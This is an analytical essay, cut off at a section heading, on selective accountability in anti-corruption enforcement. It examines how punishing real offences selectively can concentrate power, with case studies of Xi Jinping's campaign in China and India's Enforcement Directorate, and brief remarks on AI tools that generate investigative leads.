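# Selective accountability: how choosing whom to punish can concentrate power, and what AI investigation tools change

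## How punishing real offences can increase the punisher's power

Selective accountability means holding some wrongdoers to account and sparing comparable ones because of their relation to the enforcer. The enforcer, who decides who faces investigation, charges or an audit, may be a prosecutor, a tax agency, a party's disciplinary office, or a president who can give orders to all of them. The practice matters most in fights over corruption, where many officials may have broken the law and the government has a say in which of them are held to account. In *Convicting Politicians for Corruption*, a review of research on why some politicians face prosecution and others do not, Da Ros and Gehrke note that people often see convictions as proof that nobody is above the law, but just as often attribute them to a politicised justice system.

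Both readings can be right about the same case. The Global Anticorruption Blog's *Political Bias in U.S. Anticorruption Enforcement* describes the unease people feel when the evidence shows that the targets broke the law, but someone may have picked them because of a partisan or factional conflict. Any such case raises three separate questions: whether the offences were real, whether political position biased the selection, and whether the outcome added to power concentration. Power concentration means a lasting shift of control over offices, money or decisions to fewer people, with fewer checks on them. A yes to one question does not settle the other two. Artificial intelligence is relevant because software can search records for offences with little effort, while someone still decides whose records to search.

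### Fabrication, triage and unintended bias

Selective accountability can work by punishing real offences, without fabricating charges. Trust Radio's *Anti-corruption for 2027 election?*, a commentary on Nigerian politics, cites a scholar named Pierce for the point that corruption accusations there can be true and still serve as a "highly selective political weapon", while corruption by other officials continues with the authorities' knowledge. A September 2026 Transparency International brief on the "instrumentalisation" of anti-corruption work uses that word for a wider range of abuses, including both baseless cases and the misuse of sound ones.

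Choy (2020), in *Kompromat* (Russian shorthand for compromising material), uses an economic model of government by blackmail to explain why an unscrupulous ruler who could jail anybody would still pursue real offences. The model assumes that punishment works best when citizens support it, and that citizens want criminals to suffer even when they gain nothing from it. A ruler who can publish proof of a crime can therefore threaten a target more effectively than one who picks on innocent people, and can extract more. Choy gives Dublin in 1916 as the opposite case. Most Irish people opposed the Easter Rising until the British government executed its leaders, whom the public thought misguided but brave. Choy assumes the public's desire for retribution rather than measuring it, and the model is mainly about money. The logic seems to apply to political office too, since removing a rival provokes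 less opposition when the public thinks the rival deserved it.

Triage is harder to distinguish from selective accountability, because every enforcer with a limited budget does not pursue most offences. In his speech "The Federal Prosecutor" on 1 April 1940, US Attorney General Robert Jackson told the country's chief federal prosecutors that even ten times the Justice Department's staff could not reach every probable violation of federal law (reprinted in The Jackson List's *The Federal Prosecutor in 1940 and in Hope Even Today*, 2026). Capacity is still limited today. Hagan Scotten's *Principles Over the Principles* (2026) gives figures of more than 6,000 federal prosecutors in 2022 and 69,802 criminal cases in 2024. Somebody must therefore have enforcement discretion, the freedom to decide which known or suspected offences to pursue.

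Jackson wanted prosecutors to use that freedom to pursue the most flagrant, most harmful and most provable offences. None of these criteria depends on who the offender is. He was afraid of prosecutors "picking the man and then searching the law books" for something to charge him with. He thought there were so many crimes that a prosecutor could probably find some technical breach by almost anyone.

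Bias can also arise unintentionally. If most complaints come from the capital, and the opposition governs the capital, opposition officials will face more investigations even under a scrupulous prosecutor. Enforcement is selective accountability only if the target's relation to the enforcer explains why they were chosen. The evidence for this comes from comparing the target with someone who did much the same thing, and against whom the evidence is as strong, but whose political position is different. US courts call such offenders "similarly situated".

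Real pairs of cases seldom match neatly. Ang Collan Granillo (2017), in *Corrupting Accountability*, begins with two former Mexican governors. Luis Armando Reynoso Femat went to jail in 2013 over illegal land sales and again in 2015 on a charge of fiscal fraud. Nobody had arrested Mario Marín by the time she wrote, although a Supreme Court commission had found that he violated a journalist's rights. The contrast is troubling, but the offences and the evidence differ, so the pair alone cannot prove that politics was the reason. Courts and statisticians have stricter tests for whether politics influenced who was punished.

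### The mechanism and what it needs

Selective punishment can increase the enforcer's power through a series of steps, any of which can fail. Many people have committed provable offences, but the enforcer can pursue only a few of them, and it chooses whom to pursue based on loyalty. Rivals lose office, allies learn that loyalty protects them, and everyone else keeps quiet.

For selective punishment to increase the punisher's power, offences must be common and provable. An enforcer that targets rivals in a mostly honest civil service will find few offences to punish. Broad laws give it more to choose from, as does habitual rule-breaking, which some rulers encourage. Darden (2008) found in *The Integrity of Corrupt States* that where leaders track graft and allow it as an informal payment for compliance, officials have a reason to obey and leaders can threaten them with prosecution.

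To gain power this way, an enforcer needs the freedom to leave an offence alone, and a shortage of money or investigators provides a respectable reason for doing so. In Choy's model, rule by blackmail is more likely when the state's ability to detect crime cheaply is very low or very high than when it is in between, so better detection does not reliably end it. Holding evidence against someone without using it gives the enforcer influence over them, or leverage. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, prime minister of Pakistan in the 1970s, kept a "dossier cell" whose agents wrote up crimes by members of the elite. A later government report found no sign that legal action had followed. An AI-enabled actor (a person, party, agency or company whose reach depends on AI systems it controls) could do the same with flags, which are automated alerts that a person or transaction may involve an offence. It could act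 on some and keep the rest on file.

Choosing whom to punish by loyalty requires control over who opens a case. Independent judges are the usual safeguard, but as Ang Collan Granillo points out, the prosecutor acts before the judge, and in many countries is part of the executive. A judge can acquit an innocent rival but can do nothing about a guilty ally whom nobody charges.

That leaves restraint largely to the prosecutors themselves. Green and Roiphe (2025) argue in *Under Political Pressure* that US prosecutors have a legal duty, not just a custom, to keep partisan goals out of charging decisions. Scotten trusts individual character more than the Justice Department's written principles, which now run to 23,000 words, compared with fewer than 2,000 in Jackson's speech. Both legal duty and personal character are weak restraints when superiors want particular people charged and can replace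 any prosecutor who refuses. A Jackson List note on the speech's 86th anniversary describes a department whose leaders act on political animus and which has lost experienced staff to resignations and firings.

According to Ang Collan Granillo, whether rivals then lose office depends on how independent the courts are, how much graft the target really committed and how the public responds. The public may respond badly, as it did in Mexico in 2005. President Vicente Fox began proceedings to lift the immunity of Andrés Manuel López Obrador, the mayor of Mexico City and a leading candidate for the next presidential election, over a charge of contempt of court. The Chamber of Deputies agreed, protesters called the case a political manoeuvre, and Fox dropped it.

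Courts may also be biased. Bakhtawar Ali compared opposition politicians who had narrowly won or lost elections and faced charges in Pakistan's anti-corruption courts. The two groups should be about equally guilty, but winning made conviction more likely. Evidence of wrongdoing is therefore a poor explanation for the gap, though the finding doesn't show how prosecutors chose whom to charge. A conviction shifts power for long only if the enforcer can influence who fills the empty seat. If voters elect another member of the same opposition party, the enforcer loses most of the gain.

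Leaders can deal with a rival without prosecution, for example through a payoff or intimidation outside the law. Ang Collan Granillo therefore predicts, contrary to the usual view of democracy, that elected leaders will prosecute other politicians more often than autocrats do, partly because autocrats can intimidate them instead. In her data on Mexican governors over 27 years, investigations were more frequent in states with democratic institutions, as she predicted, and the pattern was consistent with political use of the courts. Convictions of many politicians are therefore weak evidence of accountability.

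Selective punishment teaches allies to stay loyal only if they can see the pattern and believe they would lose their protection by defecting. *The Factional Logic of Political Protection in Authoritarian Regimes* calls this "selective protection" and treats it as a way for a dictator to hold a coalition together. The Basel Institute on Governance's *How informal power networks can instrumentalise anti-corruption institutions* describes a conflict that makes it attractive, in which the public demands action on corruption but the ruling network depends on corruption to survive. Prosecuting outsiders satisfies the public demand while leaving the network intact.

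Everyone else keeps quiet if they have something to hide or cannot be sure they don't. People with clean records, in jobs the enforcer does not control, have much less to fear. Where enough of them hold office, selective punishment stops increasing the enforcer's power.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 officials, 100 are rivals of the enforcer. Forty per cent of the rivals and 40 per cent of the others have committed a provable offence, so 40 rivals and 360 other officials are guilty. The budget allows 40 investigations, and every investigation of a guilty official ends in a charge.

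| | Random draw | Targeted choice |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals investigated | about 4 | 40 |
| Others investigated | about 36 | 0 |
| Rivals charged | 1 or 2 | about 16 |
| Others charged | about 14 | 0 |
| Hit rate | 40 per cent | 40 per cent |
| Guilty rivals left alone | about 38 | about 24 |
| Guilty others left alone | about 346 | 360 |

The share of investigations that find a provable offence (the hit rate) is the same either way, and so is the total number of charges, about 16. An auditor could read all 40 files from the targeted choice and find nothing wrong with any of them.

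The auditor might notice that every file concerns a rival, although rivals make up a tenth of officials. The enforcer can answer that the rivals are the corrupt ones. The auditor can check this only by comparing them with the other 900 officials, whom nobody investigated. The random draw would have made that comparison possible, with about 36 investigations outside the rival camp leading to about 14 charges, the same rate as among rivals. Ang Collan Granillo raises a similar objection to research that relies on prosecution rates, which overlooks the cases that nobody brought.

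A shrewder enforcer would use ten of its 40 investigations on expendable people outside the rival camp. It would still charge about 12 rivals, compared with the one or two expected if it chose its targets at random, and it could cite the four convictions outside that camp as proof that it was even-handed.

The result depends on 40 per cent of officials having offended. If only 2 per cent had, 40 investigations of rivals would yield less than one charge on average, and an enforcer determined to remove them would have to invent offences.

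### The reply that the targets were guilty anyway

Defenders of such a campaign can reply that its targets committed the offences. The legal scholar Ernest van den Haag gave the bluntest version of this reply in *The Ultimate Punishment* (1986), a defence of the death penalty. He argued that guilt is personal, so a murderer's punishment is no less deserved if an equally guilty one goes free. He thought this held even if the state chose by lottery which of the guilty to execute, or executed guilty black people and spared guilty white ones. Full equality, he argued, would require the same court to try every offender at the same time, so unequal justice is the best anyone can do. He thought it better than letting punishable people go for equality's sake. His *Can Any Legal Punishment of the Guilty Be Unjust to Them?* (1987) added that offenders knowingly risk the penalty.

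Hugo Adam Bedau (1987), in *Justice in Punishment and Assumption of Risks*, answered van den Haag that equally guilty people may receive different punishments only for relevant reasons, and that every offender has a right to a sentence that ignores irrelevant ones. Their dispute is about what the state owes the defendant, and van den Haag's side is strong, because a colleague's theft does not entitle an embezzler to keep the money.

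In the worked example, people other than the 16 charged rivals can complain about the shift in power: the voters who chose those rivals, and everyone living under the 360 guilty officials who stay in post. Even if all 16 convictions are deserved, the enforcer ends up with fewer opponents and with hundreds of colleagues who dare not oppose it, because they depend on its goodwill to avoid charges. Ordinary citizens seem able to see a prosecution as both deserved and a means of gaining power. Ang Collan Granillo studied public accounts of two Mexican operations, the 1989 arrest of an oil-union leader and a 2009 sting against officials in Michoacán, and found that people considered both authoritarian moves against opponents, but also legally sound and desirable.

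Jackson, by then a Supreme Court justice, came close to stating the complaint about power in his concurring opinion in *Railway Express Agency, Inc. et al. v. New York* (1949). New York City had banned advertising on vehicles but let owners advertise their own goods. Jackson reasoned that officials who must impose a rule on everybody risk a political backlash, and that officials who may "pick and choose only a few" escape it. He was writing about ordinances, and he voted to uphold this one, so the opinion applies here only by analogy, but the analogy is close. A government that charges only 16 rivals upsets nobody whose support it needs. If it charged all 400 guilty officials, it would anger 360 people outside the rival camp, many of them its own supporters, and might soon find reasons to soften the law.

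In the example, the campaign should be compared with a random draw rather than with no enforcement, because a random draw would take the same resources and produce as many charges. The claim that some enforcement is better than none is stronger where a ruler will permit either cases against rivals or no cases at all. There, the campaign does get 16 offenders charged, and it may also deter others. *The Factional Logic of Political Protection in Authoritarian Regimes* argues that a dictator can discourage graft and keep a faction strong at the same time.

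The evidence across countries is unclear. Transparency International examined eight countries with signs of instrumentalisation over the past decade. All eight declined on indices of democratic accountability, but on its Corruption Perceptions Index some improved and others got worse. Because it selected countries that already showed such signs, its brief cannot establish what the misuse caused, and perceptions may miss corruption among the elite. Transparency International also warns that people could use talk of instrumentalisation to discredit genuine investigations. Guilty politicians have a strong reason to claim selective enforcement, so the claim carries little weight until someone can identify a comparable offender whom the enforcer left alone.

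## China's anti-corruption campaign since 2012

Xi Jinping became general secretary of the Chinese Communist Party in November 2012 and soon began the largest anti-corruption campaign in the party's history, which is still running. In October 2026 a senior discipline official said 7.9 million people had been punished since 2012 (Hürriyet Daily News, *China ruling party says ‘eliminated dangers’ after 33 expelled*, 2026). Observers have argued from the start about whether Xi wanted to clean up the party or get rid of rivals. The party publishes the names of many officials it investigates, so researchers have been able to test parts of both claims.

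### From party inquiry to court

The Central Commission for Discipline Inspection, a party body with branches at every level of government, enforces the campaign. Lorentzen and Lu (2018), in *Personal Ties, Meritocracy, and China’s Anti-Corruption Campaign*, explain why a party office can bring down state officials. Party members hold almost all senior government posts, and they must obey their superiors. The party also treats the courts as its tool and reserves the right to investigate and punish its own members.

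Qian and Tang's *Tackling Corruption through Top-Down Political Campaigns* divides a case into four steps. The commission receives a tip and gathers evidence. If it finds enough, it detains the official at an undisclosed place for interrogation. In the campaign's early years, this detention was called *shuanggui*, and the official could not see a lawyer, colleagues or family. The commission then decides on party discipline, up to expulsion, and passes any suspected crimes to state prosecutors. Finally, the prosecutors take the case to court.

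Announced investigations almost always end in conviction because the commission announces them late. Lorentzen and Lu write that by the time the commission is ready to detain someone, it has usually satisfied itself that the person is guilty, and the legal system follows its lead. They looked for investigations that ended in dropped charges or exoneration and found none. The conviction rate of close to 100 per cent among announced cases therefore mostly reflects which cases the commission chooses to announce. A conviction adds little independent evidence of guilt, especially since investigators in some places reportedly beat suspects or deprived them of sleep to get confessions, according to Qian and Tang.

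Most people the party punishes are never tried in court. The party investigated 1.41 million officials between late 2012 and mid-2017, but only 5,400 of them received a criminal sentence, according to official statistics cited in Li and Manion's *The Decline of Factions* (2022). Senior officials were punished much more harshly. Of the 107 provincial-level officials who lost their posts and whose punishments Li and Manion found, 87 faced criminal charges. Those who received a fixed prison term got thirteen years on average.

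Before Xi, local party leaders controlled the discipline offices that were supposed to watch them. Qian and Tang cite a 2007 estimate by the political scientist Minxin Pei that a corrupt official had less than a 3 per cent chance of prosecution. Xi put the local offices under Beijing's command and sent out inspection teams that kept their targets secret until the last moment. In 2018 the government added a National Supervision Commission, which shares an office with the party's commission. Carothers (2021) explains that the new commission can investigate state employees outside the party, and that trials can now use evidence from its inquiries directly. These changes made it harder for a provincial boss to shield his friends and gave the leadership in Beijing more say over who is shielded.

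### Whom the first wave reached

Lorentzen and Lu collected every investigation that the commission announced on its website from November 2012 to September 2015. Their list had more than 1,000 names, including 82 officials at the rank of deputy provincial governor or higher. Chinese journalists normally have to keep quiet about misconduct by powerful officials, but once the party has condemned an official, they can publish what they already knew. Lorentzen and Lu searched this coverage, along with party and court documents, for reports that one fallen official had been another's patron.

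They then ranked the officials with PageRank, the algorithm Google's founders devised for ranking web pages. An official scores highly if he has many clients, and higher still if those clients have many clients of their own. The top three were Zhou Yongkang, Ling Jihua and Su Rong. Zhou had overseen the security apparatus and was the first member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's top leadership body, to face corruption charges. Ling had been a close adviser to Xi's predecessor, Hu Jintao, and Su had run Jiangxi province. Bo Xilai, the Chongqing party chief, ranked only 49th, although many people considered him the one politician of Xi's generation who might have challenged Xi for the leadership.

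Lorentzen and Lu reason that a leader determined to remove his greatest rival would have purged everyone who might have backed that rival, so Bo's low rank counts against the idea that the campaign was mainly about power. They call this only suggestive, and it does look weak. Bo lost his Chongqing post in March 2012, eight months before the data begin, so the party may have dealt with some of his circle before then. The ranking also covers only links between people who fell, so a patron whose clients all kept their jobs would score near the bottom. Zhou could have been a threat without wanting Xi's job. Global Anticorruption Blog's *Twelve Years Later, Did China’s Sweeping Anticorruption Campaign Deliver?* describes Zhou and his associates as a rival power base whose downfall centralised Xi's authority.

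There is better evidence that the campaign pursued real corruption. In 2012 the World Bank asked 2,700 private firms in 23 cities to rate, from 0 to 4, how much various problems obstructed their business. Lorentzen and Lu compared the ratings for licences, courts and corruption with the number of officials from each city whom the party later indicted. In all twelve versions of the comparison, cities with worse ratings had more indictments. The link was clearest for courts. Three of the other results were not statistically significant, which is unsurprising with only 23 cities.

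They also studied the careers of city mayors and party secretaries between 2006 and 2012. In most provinces, leaders were more likely to be promoted if their city's economy grew faster than others in the province, or if they had worked in the provincial general office, a common route to higher posts. In Sichuan, Shanxi and Jiangxi, where Zhou, Ling and Su had the most influence, neither factor helped and both may have hurt. Promotion there went more often to leaders who had served alongside many colleagues whom the party later indicted.

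Across the country, officials who had risen despite slow economic growth and no general-office experience were more likely to be indicted after 2012. That combination added about 13 percentage points to the risk, in a group where about 11 per cent were indicted overall. The estimate is only just statistically significant. Lorentzen and Lu think these officials had bought their promotions or joined in their superiors' corruption.

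The promotion results would look much the same if the campaign had been a factional purge. Lorentzen and Lu measure a city's corruption by later indictments, so if the commission had gone after the three men's clients for political reasons, cities with many of those clients would have looked corrupt. An official who rises with a poor record also probably has a patron, and a purge of that patron's network would catch him whether or not he had paid for the job. The World Bank survey avoids this problem because firms answered it before the campaign began.

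### The 41 officials with ties to Xi

To test whether ties to Xi protected officials, Lorentzen and Lu studied the 322 people who sat on provincial party standing committees in 2012, just before Xi took over. Each committee is made up of the dozen or so most powerful people in a province. They counted an official as potentially tied to Xi if the two came from the same province, had attended the same university or had worked in the same unit at the same time.

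| | Indicted in the first wave | Not indicted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential tie to Xi | 0 | 41 | 41 |
| No such tie | 27 | 254 | 281 |

At the average rate, about three of the 41 officials with ties to Xi would have been indicted, but none were. Lorentzen and Lu put the probability of this result at 3.4 per cent if both groups had faced the same risk. The finding depends on very few people, however. If one of the 27 indicted officials had had ties to Xi, the probability of a count that low would have been about 11 per cent, and most researchers would have seen no clear difference.

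Whether other leaders could protect their associates was harder to establish. Reporters revealed an official's connection to Zhou, Ling or Su only after that official had fallen, so known connections and indictments were bound to go together. Lorentzen and Lu dealt with this by estimating two equations jointly. The first predicts how strong each official's connection to one of the three men was, based on shared birthplace, workplace and university. The second feeds that strength into the risk of indictment:

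propensity to be indicted = constant + β × (ties to the other six Standing Committee members) + δ × (age, rank and career) + γ × (strength of connection to Zhou, Ling or Su) + chance

In the model, an official is indicted when this propensity is above zero. A negative β means that knowing a serving leader made indictment less likely, and a positive γ means that knowing one of the three fallen men made it more likely. Lorentzen and Lu found a positive γ, but it was significant only at the 10 per cent level, and in one of the four versions it was not significant at that level. They could not distinguish β from zero, and they conclude that the other six leaders were unwilling or unable to protect their associates. With only 27 indictments, though, they could easily have missed a modest protective effect.

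Lorentzen and Lu left the 41 officials with ties to Xi out of this model and analysed the other 281. None of the 41 fell, so the best-fitting protective effect would have been infinitely strong, which the model cannot estimate. The finding about Xi therefore comes from the simple table, which does not adjust for age, rank or career. That could matter because, in the model, officials who had worked in central government were much less likely to be indicted, whichever leaders they knew. If Xi's contacts had more of that experience than other officials, it might partly explain why none of them fell.

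It is also unclear whether any of the 41 had committed an offence. Xi might have surrounded himself with unusually honest people throughout his career. Lorentzen and Lu think this conflicts sharply with Bloomberg's 2012 reporting on his family's wealth, though they concede that Chen and Kung's study of land sales gives it some support. Without evidence of how many of the 41 had committed comparable offences, the finding is a good reason to suspect protection but falls well short of proving it.

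### Purge or clean-up

Later scholars have often cited Lorentzen and Lu without mentioning their result about Xi. Qian and Tang, who argue that the campaign is a genuine effort to preserve the party's legitimacy, cite them for the claim that factional ties did not affect anyone's chance of investigation. That claim fits the estimates for the other six leaders, but it leaves out the 41 officials and the extra risk for people connected to Zhou, Ling and Su.

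Other researchers stress factional targeting. Li and Manion list Zhu and Zhang (2017) among those who see accusations of wrongdoing as a way for leaders to eliminate rivals. In 2016, Manion had argued that the campaign should be taken seriously as an attack on endemic corruption.

The size of the campaign supports the view that it targeted corruption and not only Xi's rivals. Xi cannot have millions of personal rivals, and Li and Manion point out that the further down a purge reaches, the less sense it makes to see it as an attack on the leader's enemies. Corruption was also widespread. Qian and Tang cite an estimate that at least half of China's officials in the early 2000s had engaged in some form of it. Some kinds of corruption seem to have declined under Xi. Chen and Kung found that local governments had been selling land to politically connected firms at steep discounts, and that this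 practice shrank sharply as the campaign spread.

However, the campaign's size is little evidence of how the commission chose its targets at the top, because it could punish hundreds of thousands of village officials and clerks for real offences while sparing a few dozen powerful people in Beijing. Carothers believes the campaign did much more than settle scores, but he thinks the elite cases were selective and avoided Xi's family and close allies.

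Carothers sees the campaign as an all-purpose tool of government. He classified 459 reforms that 30 institutions, mostly provincial governments, reported after a round of party inspections in 2018. Just under 30 per cent concerned corruption. The rest dealt with poor management, weak implementation of party policy, and insufficient loyalty to Xi and the party. Discipline officers have also punished people for failures unrelated to bribery, including 1,112 officials in Beijing who neglected their duties during the Covid-19 outbreak.

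Punishing officials for disloyalty complicates the question of whether their offences were real, because the party itself defines and judges disloyalty, whereas an outsider could in principle check the evidence a bribe leaves. An enforcer that can punish disloyalty also has less need to find real corruption among its opponents.

According to the Global Anticorruption Blog, Xi could sincerely regard corruption as a threat and still find it convenient to start with his rivals. Lorentzen and Lu similarly conclude that the campaign both strengthened the party and consolidated Xi's power.

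### Provincial bosses stop promoting their own people

Li and Manion studied officials who survived the purge. They asked how provincial party secretaries, who decide promotions one level down, responded when the commission began arresting people around them. Their data cover 667 officials who ran China's 333 prefectures (the level below the province) between 2013 and 2017. They counted an official as a provincial secretary's client if he had first reached prefecture rank during that secretary's term. They measured the threat to each secretary by the number of senior officials in his province who had been purged since he took office.

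In an average year, about 8 per cent of the prefecture leaders won promotion. Each additional senior official who fell in the province cut a client's chance of promotion by at least 2.5 percentage points. In Shanxi, where nine senior officials fell, neither of the two party secretaries of the period promoted any clients. Li and Manion attribute this to the bosses' fear. Xi's campaign condemned factions as well as graft, and a boss could show Beijing that he was not building a faction by passing over his own clients.

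Li and Manion tested other explanations. Clients performed about as well as other officials and were no more likely to lose their jobs for corruption, so incompetence does not account for the pattern. They found no such effect in 2008–12, when only 14 senior provincial officials fell, compared with 112 in the next five years. The smaller crackdown apparently did not frighten bosses enough to change whom they promoted.

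Li and Manion found that Xi's clients among provincial party secretaries held back from promoting their own clients at least as much as other secretaries did. This suggests the campaign was not meant to eliminate every faction but Xi's. If it had been, his clients should have felt free to promote theirs. But the study defined Xi's clients as party secretaries who first reached that post under him and whom he had not purged. All of them therefore survived by definition, so the study cannot establish whether being Xi's client made an official safer.

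The study suggests that selective punishment can concentrate power even when loyalty does not reliably protect allies. China's provincial bosses could not be sure what would keep them safe, so they stopped building their own networks. Li and Manion conclude that this strengthened the party's formal hierarchy, which Xi heads.

### The campaign reaches Xi's allies

The campaign has grown since then. In 2018 the authorities punished 621,000 people, a record at the time. For the first nine months of 2026, the Central Commission for Discipline Inspection and the National Supervision Commission (2026) reported 680,000, including 105 people of provincial or ministerial rank or above. About 467,000 of them were villagers, company staff and others outside the official ranks. Qian and Tang give a figure of 4.09 million for 2013 to 2021, and the commission now claims 7.9 million. If both figures count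 the same thing, the yearly pace has risen by more than half.

In the same nine months the two commissions dealt with 2.15 million leads and opened 800,000 cases. Several leads may concern one person, and many must be mistaken or malicious, but the gap is large enough to give the commissions a lot of discretion over whom to pursue. Any sound lead they set aside could give them leverage over the person it concerns, and AI systems for detecting corrupt officials, such as Zero Trust, could produce many more leads.

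The most senior cases of 2026 were in the armed forces. In January the authorities announced investigations of two generals, Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli (CNA, *China removes ex-top general Zhang from Central Military Commission*, 2026). Zhang was vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces under Xi, and Liu was chief of its joint staff. The Straits Times' *China expels two top generals from party and military, alleging disloyalty, corruption* (2026) calls Zhang a close ally of Xi.

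The party leadership expelled Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli in September. According to Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026), investigators found that they had formed cliques, been disloyal to the party and taken huge bribes for helping people get promoted. The party published these findings before military prosecutors had reviewed the case. As in 2012–15, outsiders have only the party's own account of the offences.

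In October the Central Committee, the party's wider leadership body, confirmed the expulsion of the two generals and 31 other people, a record. Xinhua's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026) lists 279 members and alternates as present. The party named 376 in 2022, according to enikos.gr's *Κίνα* (2026), a Greek news report that links the absences to the purges. Some absentees may have been ill or dead. Xi had already led the party for ten years when it chose this committee, so the purged members are very unlikely to all be holdovers from earlier leaders' factions.

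Zhang Youxia's fall shows that closeness to Xi does not guarantee an official's safety. It does not overturn the finding about 2012–15, because Lorentzen and Lu studied provincial officials and excluded military leaders for lack of information. In 2022, Li and Manion had already left open the possibility of later purges, writing that officials directly connected to Xi had not been purged "yet".

Xi may have stopped protecting anyone, leaving the commission to pursue corruption wherever it finds it. Or protection may always have depended on his trust, which Zhang lost. The charge of disloyalty fits the second explanation better, and if that explanation is correct, the campaign is still selective accountability. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to know whether equally corrupt generals whom Xi still trusts have kept their posts. The secrecy of military cases makes that very hard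 to find out.

The shift in power is easier to see in the Central Military Commission, which once had seven members. AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026) counted only two active members after the generals' removal, including Xi. The other is General Zhang Shengmin, whom the party promoted to the Politburo in October. He is also deputy secretary of the military's internal discipline commission, according to ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026). The only general left alongside Xi therefore has a job that includes investigating other officers.

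Analysts cited by Hürriyet Daily News believe the purges are meant to prepare for Xi to extend his rule at the party congress in late 2027. Having to remove his own top general may also mean that Xi is less secure than he looks. He can fill the five empty seats with people he trusts, but they will know what happened to Zhang Youxia, and they have the same reason as the provincial bosses to avoid building their own followings.

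## India's Enforcement Directorate and politicians who change party

Lorentzen and Lu had to compare different people, so they could not rule out that the officials with ties to Xi were more honest than the rest. In India, researchers can follow the same person through a change of party. A politician under investigation who joins the ruling side changes his relation to the enforcer without changing his past conduct.

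The Enforcement Directorate (ED), a national agency that investigates money laundering, handles many of the best-known cases. It belongs to the finance ministry, and the central government appoints its director. Narendra Modi's Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) has led that government since 2014, in a coalition called the National Democratic Alliance. A coalition led by the Congress party governed from 2004 to 2014.

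Money laundering means handling the proceeds of another crime, so the ED relies on another agency's case about that crime. That agency may be the Central Bureau of Investigation (CBI), which also belongs to the central government, or a state's police, who answer to the state government. If the other agency's case closes, the ED's case normally fails too.

### How the investigation itself punishes

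The ED's main powers come from the Prevention of Money Laundering Act of 2002. The agency can freeze property and, according to a 2024 Reuters report carried by Dawn, search and arrest without a warrant. People it arrests struggle to get bail because a judge may grant it only if satisfied that the accused appears not guilty and is unlikely to commit an offence while free, according to The Wire (2026), an Indian news site. The accused bears the burden of proof before any trial has tested the evidence.

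Few trials have finished. Finance ministry figures collected by The Wire show that the ED opened 6,508 cases between 2014 and December 2025. By November 2025 it had filed 1,843 prosecution complaints, its equivalent of charge sheets, according to a written reply to India's Parliament. Courts had decided only 58 cases on their merits by the end of 2025, and 55 ended in convictions.

The government often cites a conviction rate of 94.82 per cent, which counts only cases that have reached a verdict. The Wire instead divides the convictions by all cases since 2005 and gets 0.65 per cent. The ED's true success rate is unknown, and The Wire's figure is no better a guide to it because it treats thousands of undecided cases as failures.

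Cases against politicians have produced even fewer verdicts. The Ministry of Finance's *Cases registered by ED* (2025), a written answer to parliament, lists 193 cases over ten years against current and former legislators and other party figures. Two led to convictions and none to an acquittal on the merits. In nearly all of these cases, nobody outside the agency can say whether an offence took place, and the only penalty so far is whatever the ED imposed before a verdict.

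That penalty can be severe. Shortly before the 2024 general election, the ED arrested Arvind Kejriwal, chief minister of the Delhi region and a likely star campaigner for the opposition. Nawab Malik, an opposition politician from Maharashtra, was jailed in February 2022 over a land deal and was still in jail when The Wire reviewed the ED's cases in 2023. The same article quotes a Mumbai judge, M.G. Deshpande, who called the ED a "vengeful complainant" that humiliated accused people by prolonging their custody. He said this while granting bail to two builders, so the ED evidently treats people other than politicians harshly too.

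### Counting the targets

In 2022 the *Indian Express* newspaper counted the prominent politicians whom the CBI had booked, arrested, raided or questioned. Its reporters used court records, official documents and the agencies' statements, according to NDTV. NewsClick's *95% Jump in Number of Opposition Leaders in CBI net under NDA* gives the totals, and The Wire reports the newspaper's separate count for the ED.

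| Agency and period | Politicians | From the opposition | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBI, 2004–14 (Congress-led government) | 72 | 43 | 60 per cent |
| CBI, 2014–22 (BJP-led government) | 124 | 118 | 95 per cent |
| ED, 2014 to September 2022 (BJP-led government) | 121 | 115 | 95 per cent |

Reuters made its own count in 2024 from court records, party statements and media reports. It found that the ED had summoned, questioned or raided nearly 150 opposition politicians since 2014, and found four targets from the BJP.

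These numbers are lopsided enough to raise suspicion, but they don't prove bias, because nobody knows what share of the provable offences opposition politicians committed. A CBI official told the *Indian Express* that the imbalance was a coincidence. He said courts had ordered many of the cases and state governments had recommended others against their predecessors.

Courts could also order cases in the earlier period, and 29 of the CBI's 72 targets then came from Congress or its allies, which makes this reply less convincing. One was the telecom minister A. Raja, whom the CBI arrested in 2011 while his party was in the coalition, as Outlook India's *From UPA To NDA* recounts. But the parties running states and ministries also changed after 2014, so the two periods are not fully comparable.

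### The 25 who changed sides

In April 2024 the *Indian Express* published a second investigation, in which Deeptiman Tiwary found 25 prominent politicians who had joined the BJP or its allies since 2014 after central agencies took action against them. Ten came from Congress and the rest from six other parties. Tiwary concluded that 23 of them had gained a reprieve, with three cases closed and 20 stalled.

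The figure of 23 is somewhat too high. A case-by-case list in Deccan Herald has 14 open cases in which the agencies had done little or nothing since the politician switched parties. The other six "stalled" cases appear to be those of politicians who switched only in 2024, a few weeks before the article came out, which was too soon to tell whether the cases had stalled. Without those six, the share of cases that had closed or stalled is still very high, at 17 of 19. The two exceptions were Jyoti Mirdha and Y.S. Chowdary. Newslaundry's *Know Your Turncoats, Part 1* (2024) found no evidence of agency action against Mirdha, so she may not belong on the list.

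According to The News Minute, the Mumbai police closed a case against Ajit Pawar, a leading politician in Maharashtra, in October 2020, when he belonged to a state government opposed to the BJP. After the BJP regained power in the state, the case was open again. The police closed it a second time in March 2024, when he had joined the BJP's alliance, and this left the ED's own case ineffective. Both closures came while his side controlled the police, which raises suspicion of favoritism by the BJP's opponents as well as by the BJP.

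This pattern is better evidence of selection than a count of targets, because it doesn't depend on how corrupt each party is. If investigators had good grounds to pursue a politician in opposition, those grounds still existed after he changed sides, and if they never had good grounds, they should not have raided him. Either way, his treatment depended on his allegiance, unless something else changed at about the same time. For example, investigators might have looked into a reasonable suspicion and found nothing. That could easily happen once or twice, but it is a less plausible explanation for 17 cases out of 19.

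Most of the cases stayed open, and officials told Tiwary that they would act if required. Open cases give the ruling party leverage. A politician who escaped investigation by joining the BJP has a strong reason to stay, because the case could still be revived.

### Whether the cases would have stalled anyway

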